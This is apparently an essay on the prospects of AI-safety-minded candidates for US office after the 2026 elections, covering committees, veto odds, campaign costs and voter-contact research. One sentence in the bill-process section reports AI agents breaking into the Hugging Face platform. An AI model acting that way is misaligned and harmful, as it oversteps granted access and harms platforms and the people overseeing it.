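| Committee | Main role on AI | Chair in 2026 | Likely chair in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
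| House Energy and Commerce | Rules for AI companies, including the FRONTIER Act | Brett Guthrie, Kentucky | Frank Pallone, New Jersey |
| House Science, Space and Technology | Research and technical standards, including the agency that houses CAISI | Brian Babin, Texas | Zoe Lofgren, California |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | Investigations of agencies and companies | James Comer, Kentucky | Robert Garcia, California |
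| Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation | Rules for AI companies | Ted Cruz, Texas | Maria Cantwell, Washington |

Lofgren declared her candidacy for the Science chair the morning after the election, and K&L Gates expects Garcia to lead Oversight. In October, Cantwell published a framework that called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing of advanced models (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). She could not schedule a vote on it because she was then the senior minority member of Senate Commerce, where the chair schedules votes.

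The election also strengthened House Democrats' power to investigate. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers had not intended. The companies could ignore the letter because Democrats were in the minority. From January, the Democratic chair of the Oversight Committee will probably be able to follow such a letter with a subpoena. The committee's existing rules require the chair only to consult the senior Republican first. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already called for AI executives to testify under oath.

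Obernolte knows as much about AI as he did when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, but his party no longer decides whether the bill gets a markup. Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner, gained influence from the change in majority, not from new expertise. Candidates can't control which party holds the majority, and it is likely to change again, perhaps as soon as January 2029. Someone who plans to hold a seat for ten years will probably spend part of that time in the minority.

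A member of the minority party can still have influence. Under the Senate's filibuster rule, most bills need 60 votes to get past determined opposition, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If the actuary were a Republican, she would have little control over the House agenda, but Democrats might want her help persuading Republican senators. She could ask for changes to the bill in return.

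### The president's veto

Donald Trump remains president until January 2029 and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. With 257 House members and 56 senators, Democrats would need 33 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Congress has overridden only about 7 per cent of regular vetoes since 1789.

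The threat of a veto also affects what legislators write, because they often weaken a bill to get it signed, as New York legislators did with the RAISE Act. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the same in Washington and welcomes the prospect that only light rules can survive. That prospect would worry someone who thinks voluntary testing has failed.

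Legislators can avoid a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill that the president cannot easily reject, such as the annual defence bill or a spending package. Volden and Wiseman found this kind of lawmaking common in 2023–24. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try it on AI and that legislation was more likely than people expected. He also thought a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. But opponents of regulation can do the same, as Republicans did when they tried to put pre-emption in the defence bill.

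### Everything else on the agenda

Lack of time may be a bigger problem for AI bills than opposition. Lofgren's statement in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026) began with political interference in science, went on to damaged research institutions, quantum computing, climate change and fusion energy, and included only one sentence on AI regulation. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) described the many investigations of the Trump administration that the party wanted to open, each of which will take up hearing days and staff.

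Hickenlooper's letter named affordability, accountability and AI safety as the three priorities for the next two years. But K&L Gates described the agenda that Democrats had signalled as affordability, accountability and anti-corruption. How highly the party ranks AI among its priorities could matter more than how many members support testing in principle.

If the actuary spends 25 hours a week on policy and gives AI a fifth of that, she has five hours a week for it. She must also vote on farm subsidies, military aid and hundreds of other subjects. A House office can employ at most 18 permanent staff, so her most useful decision may be to assign one good aide to AI full time and let colleagues lead on most other issues.

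### Where the testing bill can stop

Suppose the actuary introduces her bill in February 2027. House officials send it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the chair can decline to act on it. That is the most likely outcome, especially since Trahan, who already sits on the committee, plans her own bill to have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. A chair who wants a testing law will probably choose Trahan's version over a newcomer's.

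So the actuary would do better to show Trahan her draft, sign on as a cosponsor and offer to find support among other new members. If the committee takes up the joint bill, members can weaken it at markup, perhaps by letting each company choose its own tester. The Speaker then has to give it floor time, and the House has to pass it. In the Senate, it has to get through another committee, get floor time again and probably win 60 votes. The House must agree to any changes the Senate makes, and the president can then veto the bill. Even if it becomes law, Congress could fail to fund the office meant to supervise the tests.

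The bill is likely to fail even if none of these steps is especially hard. If it had an even chance of clearing each of the two committees and each of the two floor votes, and then of being signed by the president, its overall chance would be one in 32, or about 3 per cent. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but a disaster or a deal between party leaders could carry a bill through all of them at once. It is therefore worth having a text ready, because Congress would have little time to write a good one after a disaster.

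Elected officials need fewer people to agree when they seek smaller results. In August 2026, Suhas Subramanyam, a first-term Virginia Democrat in the minority, sought to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The proposal came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsor of an amendment like this doesn't have to build a whole coalition, but the amendment has legal force only if the larger bill passes.

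The actuary could also press for a hearing. If she sits on the committee that holds it, she can usually question each panel of witnesses for five minutes. That is enough time to ask an executive whether the company has ever released a model after an outside tester advised against it. The answer would be on the record, and a false one could be a crime.

A letter takes even less effort. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reported that Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the director of national intelligence and the White House science office asking for a coordinated approach to AI safety. Recipients can answer vaguely or not at all, but they are more likely to take a letter seriously when both parties have signed it or when a signatory helps set the agency's budget. The most useful thing the actuary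 achieves in her first six months might be a letter asking CAISI which models it has tested and what access companies refused.

### Are most seats worth little for AI policy?

A typical bill has less than a 2 per cent chance of becoming law, and newcomers' bills do worse than average. Elections in other states can halve a member's influence overnight, and most members will never chair a committee that handles AI. A pessimist could conclude that replacing an ordinary member with someone who understands AI risk mostly adds one well-informed vote, and few votes on AI are close.

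80,000 Hours accepts these limits but thinks officials still have a lot of freedom in how they use their position. This is most plausible on issues where the parties haven't settled their views. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes some Democrats wanting to compromise with Republicans and others wanting sweeping rules. The split continued after the election. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers, whereas Lofgren talks of regulating responsibly while fostering innovation. On 20 November Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set rules quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

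Republicans disagree among themselves too, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against blocking state AI laws showed. A member of either party can take almost any position on testing without breaking with the party, which they couldn't do on abortion or taxes. Trahan worked with a Republican on a draft that leading House Democrats rejected the same day, and five months later Reuters still described her as one of the Democrats' leading voices on AI.

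Members can use this freedom when they propose bills, but the limits mostly affect which bills pass. A new member is therefore unlikely to get her own AI testing law passed in one term, but she has a fair chance of influencing the text that others eventually vote on. Seats probably vary widely in value. A member of Energy and Commerce who specialises in AI and stays for several terms could matter more than dozens of sympathetic colleagues on other committees. New members will find it harder to depart from the party line if party leaders adopt a position on AI or voters start to treat it as a test of loyalty. This possibility favours running for office soon over spending a decade preparing.

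State legislators face many of the same limits, but often less severely. California's 120 legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom about 1,200 bills in 2024, and he signed roughly 1,000. That is more than eight new laws per legislator in a year, compared with about one for every four members of Congress. Many of the Californian laws were minor, and Congress could still pre-empt state rules on AI development. Until it does, someone who mainly wants to write a law and see it enacted has much better odds in a state legislature.

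## Running for office: steps, costs and odds

Few formal rules keep people out of elected office. The Constitution requires a member of the House to be at least 25, to have been a citizen for seven years and to live in the state on election day. A senator must be at least 30 and have been a citizen for nine years. House members don't have to live in their own district, although opponents will tell voters if they don't. States set their own rules for state legislators and are often stricter about residence. Texas, for example, requires a state representative to have lived in the state for two years and in the district for one. An engineer who moved to Austin in January 2027 would be about two months short of qualifying for the November 2028 election.

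A candidate's current job can be an obstacle. The Hatch Act bars most federal civil servants from running in partisan elections, so someone who tests models at CAISI would have to resign before announcing a run for Congress. They could usually run for a nonpartisan city council while keeping the job.

### Choosing the seat and the year

Sitting officials rarely lose, so the choice of seat probably matters more than anything a candidate does afterwards. Ballotpedia's *Annual Congressional Competitiveness Report, 2024* puts the average re-election rate for House members at 93.2 per cent between 2010 and 2022, and the rate had not dropped below 85 per cent since 1964. Incumbents had a bad year in 2026, but The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027)* still lists only 11 members who lost primaries, out of roughly 370 who ran again. It also lists 61 seats whose holders were leaving.

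State legislators are about as hard to beat in a primary. Ryan (2026), in *Republican incumbents lost primaries at twice the race of democrats*, counted 180 losses among the 5,064 who sought re-election in 2026, or 3.6 per cent. In Wyoming the rate was 26 per cent, and all 14 losers were Republicans. Ryan also counted 6,137 seats up for election, so about 1,070, or one in six, had no incumbent running. Most of these open seats attract far less attention than an open seat in Congress.

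A candidate's odds also depend on the year. The 2026 election was only the third in 50 years in which a party lost both chambers of Congress at once (Gioino, *Voters were sick of incumbents*, 2026). It brought in Democrats whom nobody had expected to win, while an equally capable Republican newcomer would have done badly. One of those Democrats was LaKesha Womack, a community organiser who stunned her own party by beating a well-known Republican in North Carolina (Associated Press, *Dreams, desks and selfies*, 2026).

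2028 looks more promising for Republicans. First-term Democrats will hold dozens of districts that usually elect Republicans, and newcomers there won't have to beat a sitting Republican for the nomination. *How “wave babies” took over Congress* (Radcliffe and Marriner, 2026) expects that many of the new members won't stay in Congress for long. However, the members who lost in 2026 may run to win their seats back.

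States redraw their districts after each census, so most House candidates in 2032 will run in redrawn districts. New maps create open seats and force some incumbents to run against each other. Ryan counted more state legislators losing primaries in 2012 and 2022, the first elections after the last two rounds of redistricting, than in any other year since 2010. But a candidate can also spend a year getting to know a district and then lose it when the map changes.

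### Early money and endorsements

A House candidate's first quarterly finance report is the first hard evidence of how the campaign is going, and donors, journalists and rivals read it. After adjusting for inflation, the leading fundraisers in competitive open-seat races raised about $100,000 in their first quarter in the 1980s and 1990s, and have raised more than $300,000 in the 2020s. An engineer could raise $300,000 from 100 friends and former colleagues who each gave $3,000, but few people outside law, finance and technology could find 100 donors at that level.

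Case and Porter show in *Conceptualizing and measuring early campaign fundraising in congressional elections* that early fundraising predicts both later fundraising and electoral success. This doesn't prove that the money causes the success, since donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win.

Porter and Steelman (2023), in *No Experience Required*, studied House candidates who had never held elected office. From 2016 to 2020, those who raised more early money from outside their district were more likely to win their primaries. In earlier elections, early money from inside the district was the best predictor of winning. This is encouraging for someone whose contacts in AI live across the country, though the result is an average over three elections and many kinds of candidate.

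A weak first fundraising report drives many candidates out. In 2022, 331 House candidates raised money and then quit before the primary, compared with 22 in 1990. People who have held office before are more likely to quit. Since 2000, open-seat candidates whose early fundraising was a fifth of the leader's have had about a 24 per cent chance of dropping out if they had held office before, and 15 per cent if they had not. Newcomers may be more determined, or slower to recognise a losing position. Before announcing, a first-time candidate would do well to decide how much the first report must show, and to stop if it falls short, having spent a few months on the campaign instead of a year and a half.

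Endorsements help most when they bring workers and money. *Appendix to Bawn et al. 2022* (Bawn 2023) describes House primaries in which local party networks backed 25 candidates, 23 of whom won. The backing also discouraged others from entering. The networks presumably avoided hopeless candidates, so their support can't explain all 23 wins. Still, a newcomer should find out which candidate local party figures favour before leaving a job. If they have already chosen someone else, waiting for another seat may be better.

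### Hiring, the primary and the general election

A candidate for the state legislature may have one paid manager, or a friend who does the job unpaid. A serious House campaign usually hires a manager and a fundraiser first, because the candidate can't organise a staff while spending half the day on the phone to donors. It later adds staff to run canvassing and deal with the press, and outside firms for polling and advertising. Five staff at $6,000 a month cost $360,000 over a year, not including advertising.

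Newcomers can get training before they hire anyone. Run for Something helps young progressives enter state and local races, and the Leadership Institute trains conservatives. New Politics works with candidates from both parties who have served in the military or in national service programmes.

In a safe district, nearly all of this effort goes into the primary. Party labels don't help voters choose between members of the same party, and few voters know much about the candidates, so candidates spend most of the campaign introducing themselves. People who have never held office win much more often when they face fewer experienced rivals. In 180 House primaries between 1980 and 2022, an experienced candidate dropped out early and a non-incumbent went on to take the seat. Someone who had never held office won 21 per cent of the time when two or more other experienced candidates stayed on the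 ballot, and 42 per cent of the time when one or none did.

In a competitive district, the nominee then has a few months to appeal to people who didn't vote in the primary. A long primary can leave the winner short of time and money to do this. Inside Elections' *Repeat Candidates Largely Fall Short in the House* (2024) cites Laura Gillen, a New York Democrat who won an expensive, late primary in 2022, raised $1.8 million in total, and lost in November with 48.2 per cent of the vote. In 2024 she had no such primary, had raised $6.1 million by mid-October, and won with 51.2 per cent. Most other second attempts that year failed.

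### Costs and pay

Costs vary enormously, especially for state seats. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, each representing a few thousand people, so a candidate there can reach most voters on foot. A state senate district in California has more people than a congressional district. The campaign costs below are rough ranges for candidates who face real opposition.

| | State legislature | US House |
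|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 to 30, depending on state and chamber | 25 |
| Cost of a serious campaign | A few thousand dollars in the smallest districts, often $50,000 to $300,000, over $1 million in the most expensive | $1 million to $3 million, more in the closest general elections |
| Time | Several months, often alongside a job | A year or more, usually full-time |
| Yearly salary in office | Under $45,000 on average ($100 in New Hampshire, $142,000 in New York) | $174,000 |
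| Pay from campaign funds while running | Depends on the state; some ban it | Up to $87,000 a year |

Donors pay most of the campaign's bills, but the candidate bears the loss of income. Since 2024, FEC rules have let candidates for federal office draw a salary from campaign funds starting the day they file a statement of candidacy. The limit is half of a House member's salary or the candidate's average earnings over the previous five years, whichever is lower, and wages from another job count towards that limit. An engineer who earned $200,000 a year and campaigned full-time for 12 months would give up at least $113,000.

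Many candidates take a smaller campaign salary than the rules allow, or none. 80,000 Hours notes that they want to save the money for other campaign costs or to reassure donors, and that they often live on savings, a day job or a spouse's income instead. Opponents also attack candidates for taking a salary.

Winning a state seat may not end the financial strain. In the 45 states for which 80,000 Hours gives figures, nearly 90 per cent of legislators earn less than their state's median salary. Some legislatures are officially part-time, so members can keep another job. This is easier for a consultant or a lawyer than for a researcher at an AI company, because the company may not want to employ a legislator and voters may object to the conflict of interest.

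### How often newcomers win

80,000 Hours says that "an enterprising first-time candidate has a good chance to win an election", particularly for state legislative seats, because many offices attract little competition. In November 2026, 50 of the 100 seats in Kentucky's state house had only one candidate. Nationally, between a third and two-fifths of state legislative seats have had a candidate from only one major party in recent elections.

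An uncontested seat can still be hard to win, though. Often the other party runs nobody because its voters are badly outnumbered, so a newcomer has to beat the incumbent in a primary. The 3.6 per cent loss rate understates a challenger's chances, because most incumbents face no primary opponent. If a quarter of incumbents faced one in 2026, which would be fairly typical, about one in seven of those lost. A good challenger to a weak incumbent could have better odds.

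The claim is most convincing for open state seats. If three serious candidates compete for a safe open seat and none has a clear advantage, each has about one chance in three. Someone who can choose among several districts, or wait two years for the right incumbent to retire, probably has better odds. There are few statistics on first-time candidates for state seats, so this rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

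The data on Congress are better but more discouraging, and they seem to contradict the best-known finding on the subject. In *Evaluating (in)experience in congressional elections*, Porter and Treul (2024) report that three-quarters of new House members elected from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s had previously held elected office, but only half of those elected from 2016 to 2020 had. Experienced candidates increasingly lost primaries for safe open seats to people who had never held office. These newcomers now make up most of the top fundraisers, and among Republicans, having no political experience seems to be an advantage.

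Far more people run for the House without having held office than with that experience. About 1,700 non-incumbents ran in House primaries in 2022. About 75 new members won seats, and 63 per cent of them had held office before. Over the four decades to 2022, people who had held office made up 22 per cent of non-incumbent candidates. If that share also held in 2022, about one in eight of them won a seat, compared with about one in 50 of the other non-incumbents.

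That comparison exaggerates the value of experience, because officeholders choose their races carefully and many of the other candidates raise almost no money. A newcomer who raises $300,000 in the first quarter and runs for an open seat has much better odds than one in 50. In an unusual year, a newcomer can even beat a senior member of their own party. In 2026, Melat Kiros, a 29-year-old who had never run before, defeated Representative Diana DeGette in a Denver primary (McFall, 2026, *How one freshman photo defines the new Congress*). But 80,000 Hours itself warns that most campaigns lose, and that people usually get only a few attempts before others stop taking them seriously. A first-time candidate has "a good chance" at many open state seats but at very few seats in Congress.

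### Flynn, Wiener and Samuels

Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had co-founded an institute for AI governance, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th district, a new seat with no incumbent. Preventing pandemics was one of his main issues. His supporters included many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. One of them, the then cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, funded a super PAC that bought advertising for Flynn. Outside groups spent about $12.3 million in support of Flynn and $1.7 million in support of Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Salinas won the primary with about twice as many votes as Flynn, who came second of nine candidates.

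By mid-April, Flynn's own campaign had also raised 60 per cent more than Salinas's in itemised donations, but only 2.5 per cent of Flynn's came from within Oregon, against 80 per cent of Salinas's. The political scientist Adam Bonica found that the candidate with the most money usually wins a contested primary. Someone applied Bonica's results to Flynn's share of the money, about 90 per cent, and got a win probability of roughly 85 per cent. Flynn lost, despite also having the early money from elsewhere that Porter and Steelman found helpful to newcomers.

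Scott Wiener had held office in San Francisco since 2011, first on the city's Board of Supervisors and then in the state senate. His senate district covered the whole city, so most voters in the race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat had already seen his name on a ballot. His senate term ran until 2028, so he could run for Congress without giving it up. His opponent in November 2026 was Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat. Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led by 55.5 per cent to 44.5 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

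Ben Samuels had advised a Democratic mayor and a Republican governor before running for Congress near St. Louis as a Democrat. Trump had carried the district by 115 votes in 2020. In the last hours of the 2022 session, Missouri's Republican legislature redrew the district, making it about ten points more Republican and leaving Samuels's house about a block outside it. Samuels writes in *It's really hard to run for political office* that he dropped out because he could no longer ask people in good faith for money and time. The Democrat who ran instead lost by about 13 points.

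### Which lessons hold up

One supporter, writing just after Flynn's defeat, concluded that experience in office and recent ties to the district matter a lot, and thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. Flynn grew up in the area but moved back only in 2020. A Democratic organiser in the district complained that voters never learned what Flynn had done, despite more advertising than the area had ever seen. Klee, a businessman who sympathised with the movement but had never run a campaign, thought Flynn should have campaigned on issues that local Democrats already cared about and worked on pandemics after winning. Klee also pointed out that the billionaire's money became the biggest story of the race.

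Flynn's defeat shows that a huge spending advantage doesn't guarantee a primary win, even with no incumbent in the race. Samuels's experience shows that a competent campaign can end for reasons outside the candidate's control. Wiener won without Pelosi's support, so an endorsement from the most famous politician in a city isn't always decisive.

The three cases can't show what would have happened if a candidate had acted differently. Wiener won after 15 years in office and Flynn lost without having held any, but they ran in different cities and years, against different opponents. The idea that local office would have helped Flynn is plausible mainly because it fits the national figures on experienced candidates. There is less evidence for Klee's advice about issues. Salinas did campaign on health care, abortion and the minimum wage, but she was a sitting legislator with hundreds of donors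 in the state and might have beaten Flynn on any platform.

The supporter also guessed that more than 30 per cent of American effective altruists would have at least a 20 per cent chance of reaching Congress if they committed to a local community and practised speaking to voters. Flynn's second place is weak evidence for this. Experienced candidates won about one time in eight in 2022, so the guess implies that more than 30 per cent of a movement with many researchers and programmers could do better than the average former officeholder. The guess is less far-fetched if it allows for several attempts over a career, but people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade may not have time for that.

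Some of the advice is so easy to follow that it is worth taking on thin evidence. For example, anyone thinking of running can start voting now, because turnout records are public. Opponents attacked Flynn for having voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections, though he had spent much of that time abroad.

Samuels's lessons are mostly about the strain of running. He found it almost impossible to campaign for Congress while holding a full-time job. As a moderate, he had expected abuse from the right, but got more from the far left. He noticed himself looking over his shoulder in restaurants, and thought his family took the attacks harder than he did. He also says that Ann Wagner, the Republican incumbent, attacked a later opponent for drawing a campaign salary, although he thinks nearly everyone who runs for Congress loses money. One person's account can't show how common these problems are,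 but 80,000 Hours lists many of the same drawbacks.

### Four conditions for donors' support

People who work on AI safety have started to give money to candidates, and a newcomer might hope to rely on them. One commenter on a forum popular in that community set out when such donors would probably support a candidate:

1. The candidate is good on AI safety.
2. The candidate is visibly qualified for the office.
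3. The candidate can win the race.
4. The office is important, or offers a credible path to an important government role by about 2033.

The commenter thinks few candidates meet all four conditions. A run for the state legislature generally fails the fourth, especially in 2028 or later. People from AI safety who run for higher office out of the blue generally fail the second and third. The commenter is therefore mostly pessimistic, though without much confidence, about clever people who first think of running in 2028 or later, unless their résumé gives them an unusually good opening. They also think helping powerful incumbents feel safe in opposing the AI industry is more useful than recruiting new candidates.

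For example, Flynn met the first condition and arguably the fourth, but many Oregon voters didn't see the qualifications that his donors saw. A former head of safety at an AI company might have the same difficulty in 2028. A doctor, a military officer or a well-known local employer with the same views on AI would convince voters more easily.

Starting in state or local office helps with the second and third conditions, because a state legislator running for Congress has a record that voters can check, a list of donors and some practice at campaigning. Losing a first race at that level also sets a candidate back less. The commenter may undervalue state legislatures on the fourth condition. Alex Bores entered the New York assembly in January 2023, and the RAISE Act passed both houses two and a half years later. A state legislator who took office in January 2029 and worked at the same pace would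 get a law passed by mid-2031, provided Congress had not pre-empted it.

A state seat is a slow route to higher office. Wiener was elected to Congress about 16 years after he won his first election. Someone who won a state seat in November 2028 could run for the House in 2030 or 2032 and take office in January 2031 or 2033, which only just meets the commenter's deadline. Starting in local office takes even longer if the plan includes a state seat, although some people go straight from a city council or a mayor's office to Congress.

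Many state legislators have to give up their seats to run for Congress. Bores, whose two-year term ends in 2026, lost his House primary and will leave the assembly. Among sitting legislators with below-average early fundraising who ran for the House between 2000 and 2016, 29 per cent of those who risked their seats dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of those who didn't. Members of Congress who try to move up face the same problem. According to FiftyPlusOne's *House members keep losing their bids for higher office*, 12 of the 18 House members whose bids for other offices had reached a vote by June 2026 had failed, an unusually bad record. A four-year state senate term that ends in a presidential year, like Wiener's, allows one run for Congress without risking the seat.

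The weight a person gives the 2033 deadline depends on when they expect the most important decisions about AI. Someone who expects them before 2030 has little reason to start on a city council, and only slightly more to start in a legislature that shows no interest in AI. Someone who thinks they could come in the late 2030s has time to build a record first. Anyone in between may want to look at Virginia, New Jersey, Louisiana and Mississippi, which elect legislators in November 2027. The winners take office in January 2028, a year ahead of most people who win in 2028. Except in Louisiana, the deadlines to get on the primary ballot fall in the first few months of 2027.

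## How much a campaign can change a result

A candidate's chances depend heavily on the seat and the year, and campaign staff control neither. They can try to change voters' minds or to get more of the candidate's existing supporters to vote. Political scientists have tested both in hundreds of field experiments. Typically, a campaign contacts a random selection of voters from a list and leaves the rest alone, and researchers then compare how the two groups voted. Campaigns normally contact people they expect to respond well, so without random selection, researchers would credit them with votes they would have won anyway.

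### Changing voters' minds

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and found that visits, phone calls, mail and advertising in the last two months before a general election changed almost nobody's vote. Their best guess was that contact won over one voter in 800, and they thought the earlier studies allowed for one in 175 at most.

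For the new studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a labour group that canvasses door to door. In the randomised experiments, voters first filled in an online survey on dozens of subjects, so they would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then gave some of the people who answered the door a message about the candidates and the others a placebo message. Follow-up surveys measured the difference. Kalla and Broockman combined the studies from the last two months of the 2016 campaign with earlier ones on personal contact and found an average effect of 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 1.7).

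The same group had a much larger effect in a primary, so poor canvassing doesn't explain this result. In 2015 it canvassed for a candidate in Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor, which had no incumbent. A week after the visits, support for the candidate was about 11 points higher among people who had heard the message. In a survey in the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was nine points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

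Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election can tell from the party label whom to support. By October, voters have also heard most of what a campaign could tell them about the candidates. Primary voters usually have neither the label nor the information, so a doorstep conversation may give them their first reason to prefer one candidate. Results from ballot measures, which also have no party label, fit this pattern, since contact moved those votes by 3.2 points on average.

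The evidence on primaries is thin, though. Kalla and Broockman found seven usable estimates from earlier studies, which averaged 4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. One of them, for a visit from the candidate in person, was 42 points, with an interval from 5 to 80. The theory and the Philadelphia result make a real effect likely, but it could be anything from slight to very large. Newer work hasn't filled the gap for congressional and state races. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) covers only the race for the White House.

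The effect of canvassing also depends on its timing. In August 2016, Working America's visits in Ohio raised support for the Democratic candidate for the Senate, but the effect had disappeared by election day. The same canvassing closer to the election had no measurable effect on that race, even right after the visits. A campaign that surveys voters a few days after an early canvass will therefore tend to overestimate the canvass's effect on the vote.

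Campaigns with enough money can sometimes find voters who do respond. Working America used its early experiments in 2016 to identify such groups and then sent canvassers to them. In one state, this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition, according to a summary that Kalla and Broockman (2017) wrote for campaigns. But they measured the gains from targeting without random assignment, and they warned that the apparent exceptions to their main finding could be flukes.

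### Getting supporters to vote

Turnout is easier to study because public records show who voted. Green and Gerber (2019), in *Why Voter Mobilization Matters*, conclude from many experiments that more personal contact raises turnout more. Visits from enthusiastic volunteers work best, and unhurried phone calls also seem to work. Recorded calls rarely get anyone to vote.

*A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* (Mann and Haenschen) reanalysed 240 turnout experiments and separated November elections in even years from all others, including primaries. The table gives the average increase in turnout in percentage points. The figures for visits and calls cover only the people the campaign reached, while those for mail cover everyone on the mailing list.

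| Tactic | Primaries and other quieter elections | November elections in even years |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Calls by volunteers | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Calls by paid callers | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Mail that uses social pressure | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Other mail | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Social pressure mail might, for instance, remind people that their neighbours can find out whether they voted. It can compete with canvassing because it doesn't require anyone to be at home. If canvassers reach a fifth of the people on their list before a primary, they raise turnout across the whole list by about 0.9 percentage points. Mann and Haenschen add that many of the canvassing experiments are old and that people have become harder to reach at the door.

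When We All Vote (2025) reports that holding parties at polling places in a 2022 trial raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points across everyone it targeted, and by 2.7 points after adjusting for who was actually reached. It reports better results for 2024, which would be unusual, since few programmes add more than a point in a presidential year. The organisation was evaluating its own work, so these results deserve some caution.

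Extra turnout helps a candidate only if the extra voters, on balance, favour that candidate. If 70 per cent of the people a campaign reaches prefer its candidate, ten additional voters bring seven votes for the candidate and three against, a net gain of four. In a general election, party registration helps a campaign find its supporters. Before a primary, canvassers usually have to ask people whom they prefer and return later to those who prefer their candidate.

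In a low-turnout election, a small group can change policy by getting enough people to vote. Green and Gerber describe the 1998 election for the Kansas State Board of Education, in which a well-organised campaign brought hundreds of churchgoers to vote in low-turnout Republican primaries. Conservatives won a majority of six to four, and in August 1999 the board dropped evolution from the state's science standards by the same margin. Moderates won back the majority in 2000 and restored evolution to the standards. Green and Gerber suspect that very few Kansans changed their minds about evolution in those years, and that what mainly changed was who voted.

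### Television, and whether rivals cancel it out

Experiments on television advertising are expensive, so *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) uses the borders of television markets instead. Two neighbouring counties in the same state may have similar voters but receive different stations, and therefore different numbers of campaign advertisements. The study compares such pairs, and also tracks counties over time, in more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018.

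In a presidential race, showing 100 more advertisements than the other side during the last two months added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. The same lead added 0.04 to 0.06 points in Senate races, 0.08 to 0.09 in House races and about 0.35 in races for state treasurer. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so they are more likely to learn something new from an advertisement. Sides and colleagues estimate that each vote gained costs about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor. Advertisements shown in the summer had no effect on the result.

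The difference between these findings and Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is small. Their confidence interval for the average effect close to a general election reached about half a point, and they had less evidence on television than on visits or mail. An effect of a few hundredths of a point per 100 showings would be too small to detect in most experiments, but with a large enough advertising lead it could add up to thousands of votes.

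Large advertising leads are rare, however, because the two sides usually match each other. This lends some support to the objection that a rival will cancel out whatever a campaign adds, though 80,000 Hours doubts the objection because skilled staff are scarce. The experiments can't settle the question, because a rival doesn't know which voters are in which group and so can't respond to one group and not the other. A rival's response therefore can't explain why Kalla and Broockman found no effect in general elections. But an effect measured in a primary could shrink once the rival notices and reacts.

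Two campaigns can cancel each other's work without making either side's work useless. If each spends $5 million, the result may be about the same as if neither had spent anything, but either campaign would lose votes if it alone stopped spending. An extra $100,000 becomes worthless only if it leads the rival to spend more than it otherwise would have. Even if the rival's response won back one of every two votes gained, the work would keep half its value. Most campaigns already raise all they can, so they cannot easily respond, though a super PAC with money in reserve can. Rivals also find it harder to notice and copy a few hundred conversations than a television campaign. The objection that campaigns cancel out is therefore strongest for heavy advertising in a race that national donors follow, and much weaker for canvassing in a primary.

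### Choosing the message

Some campaigns now also run experiments to help decide what their advertisements say. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every such test that the company Swayable ran for a set of mostly Democratic campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The archive covered 617 advertisements, 146 experiments and more than 500,000 survey respondents. Because it included every test, campaigns could not hide their failures.

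The average advertisement raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These effects were measured in surveys straight after viewing, so they are far larger than a campaign could expect on election day. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* converts survey effects into field effects by dividing them by about 100.

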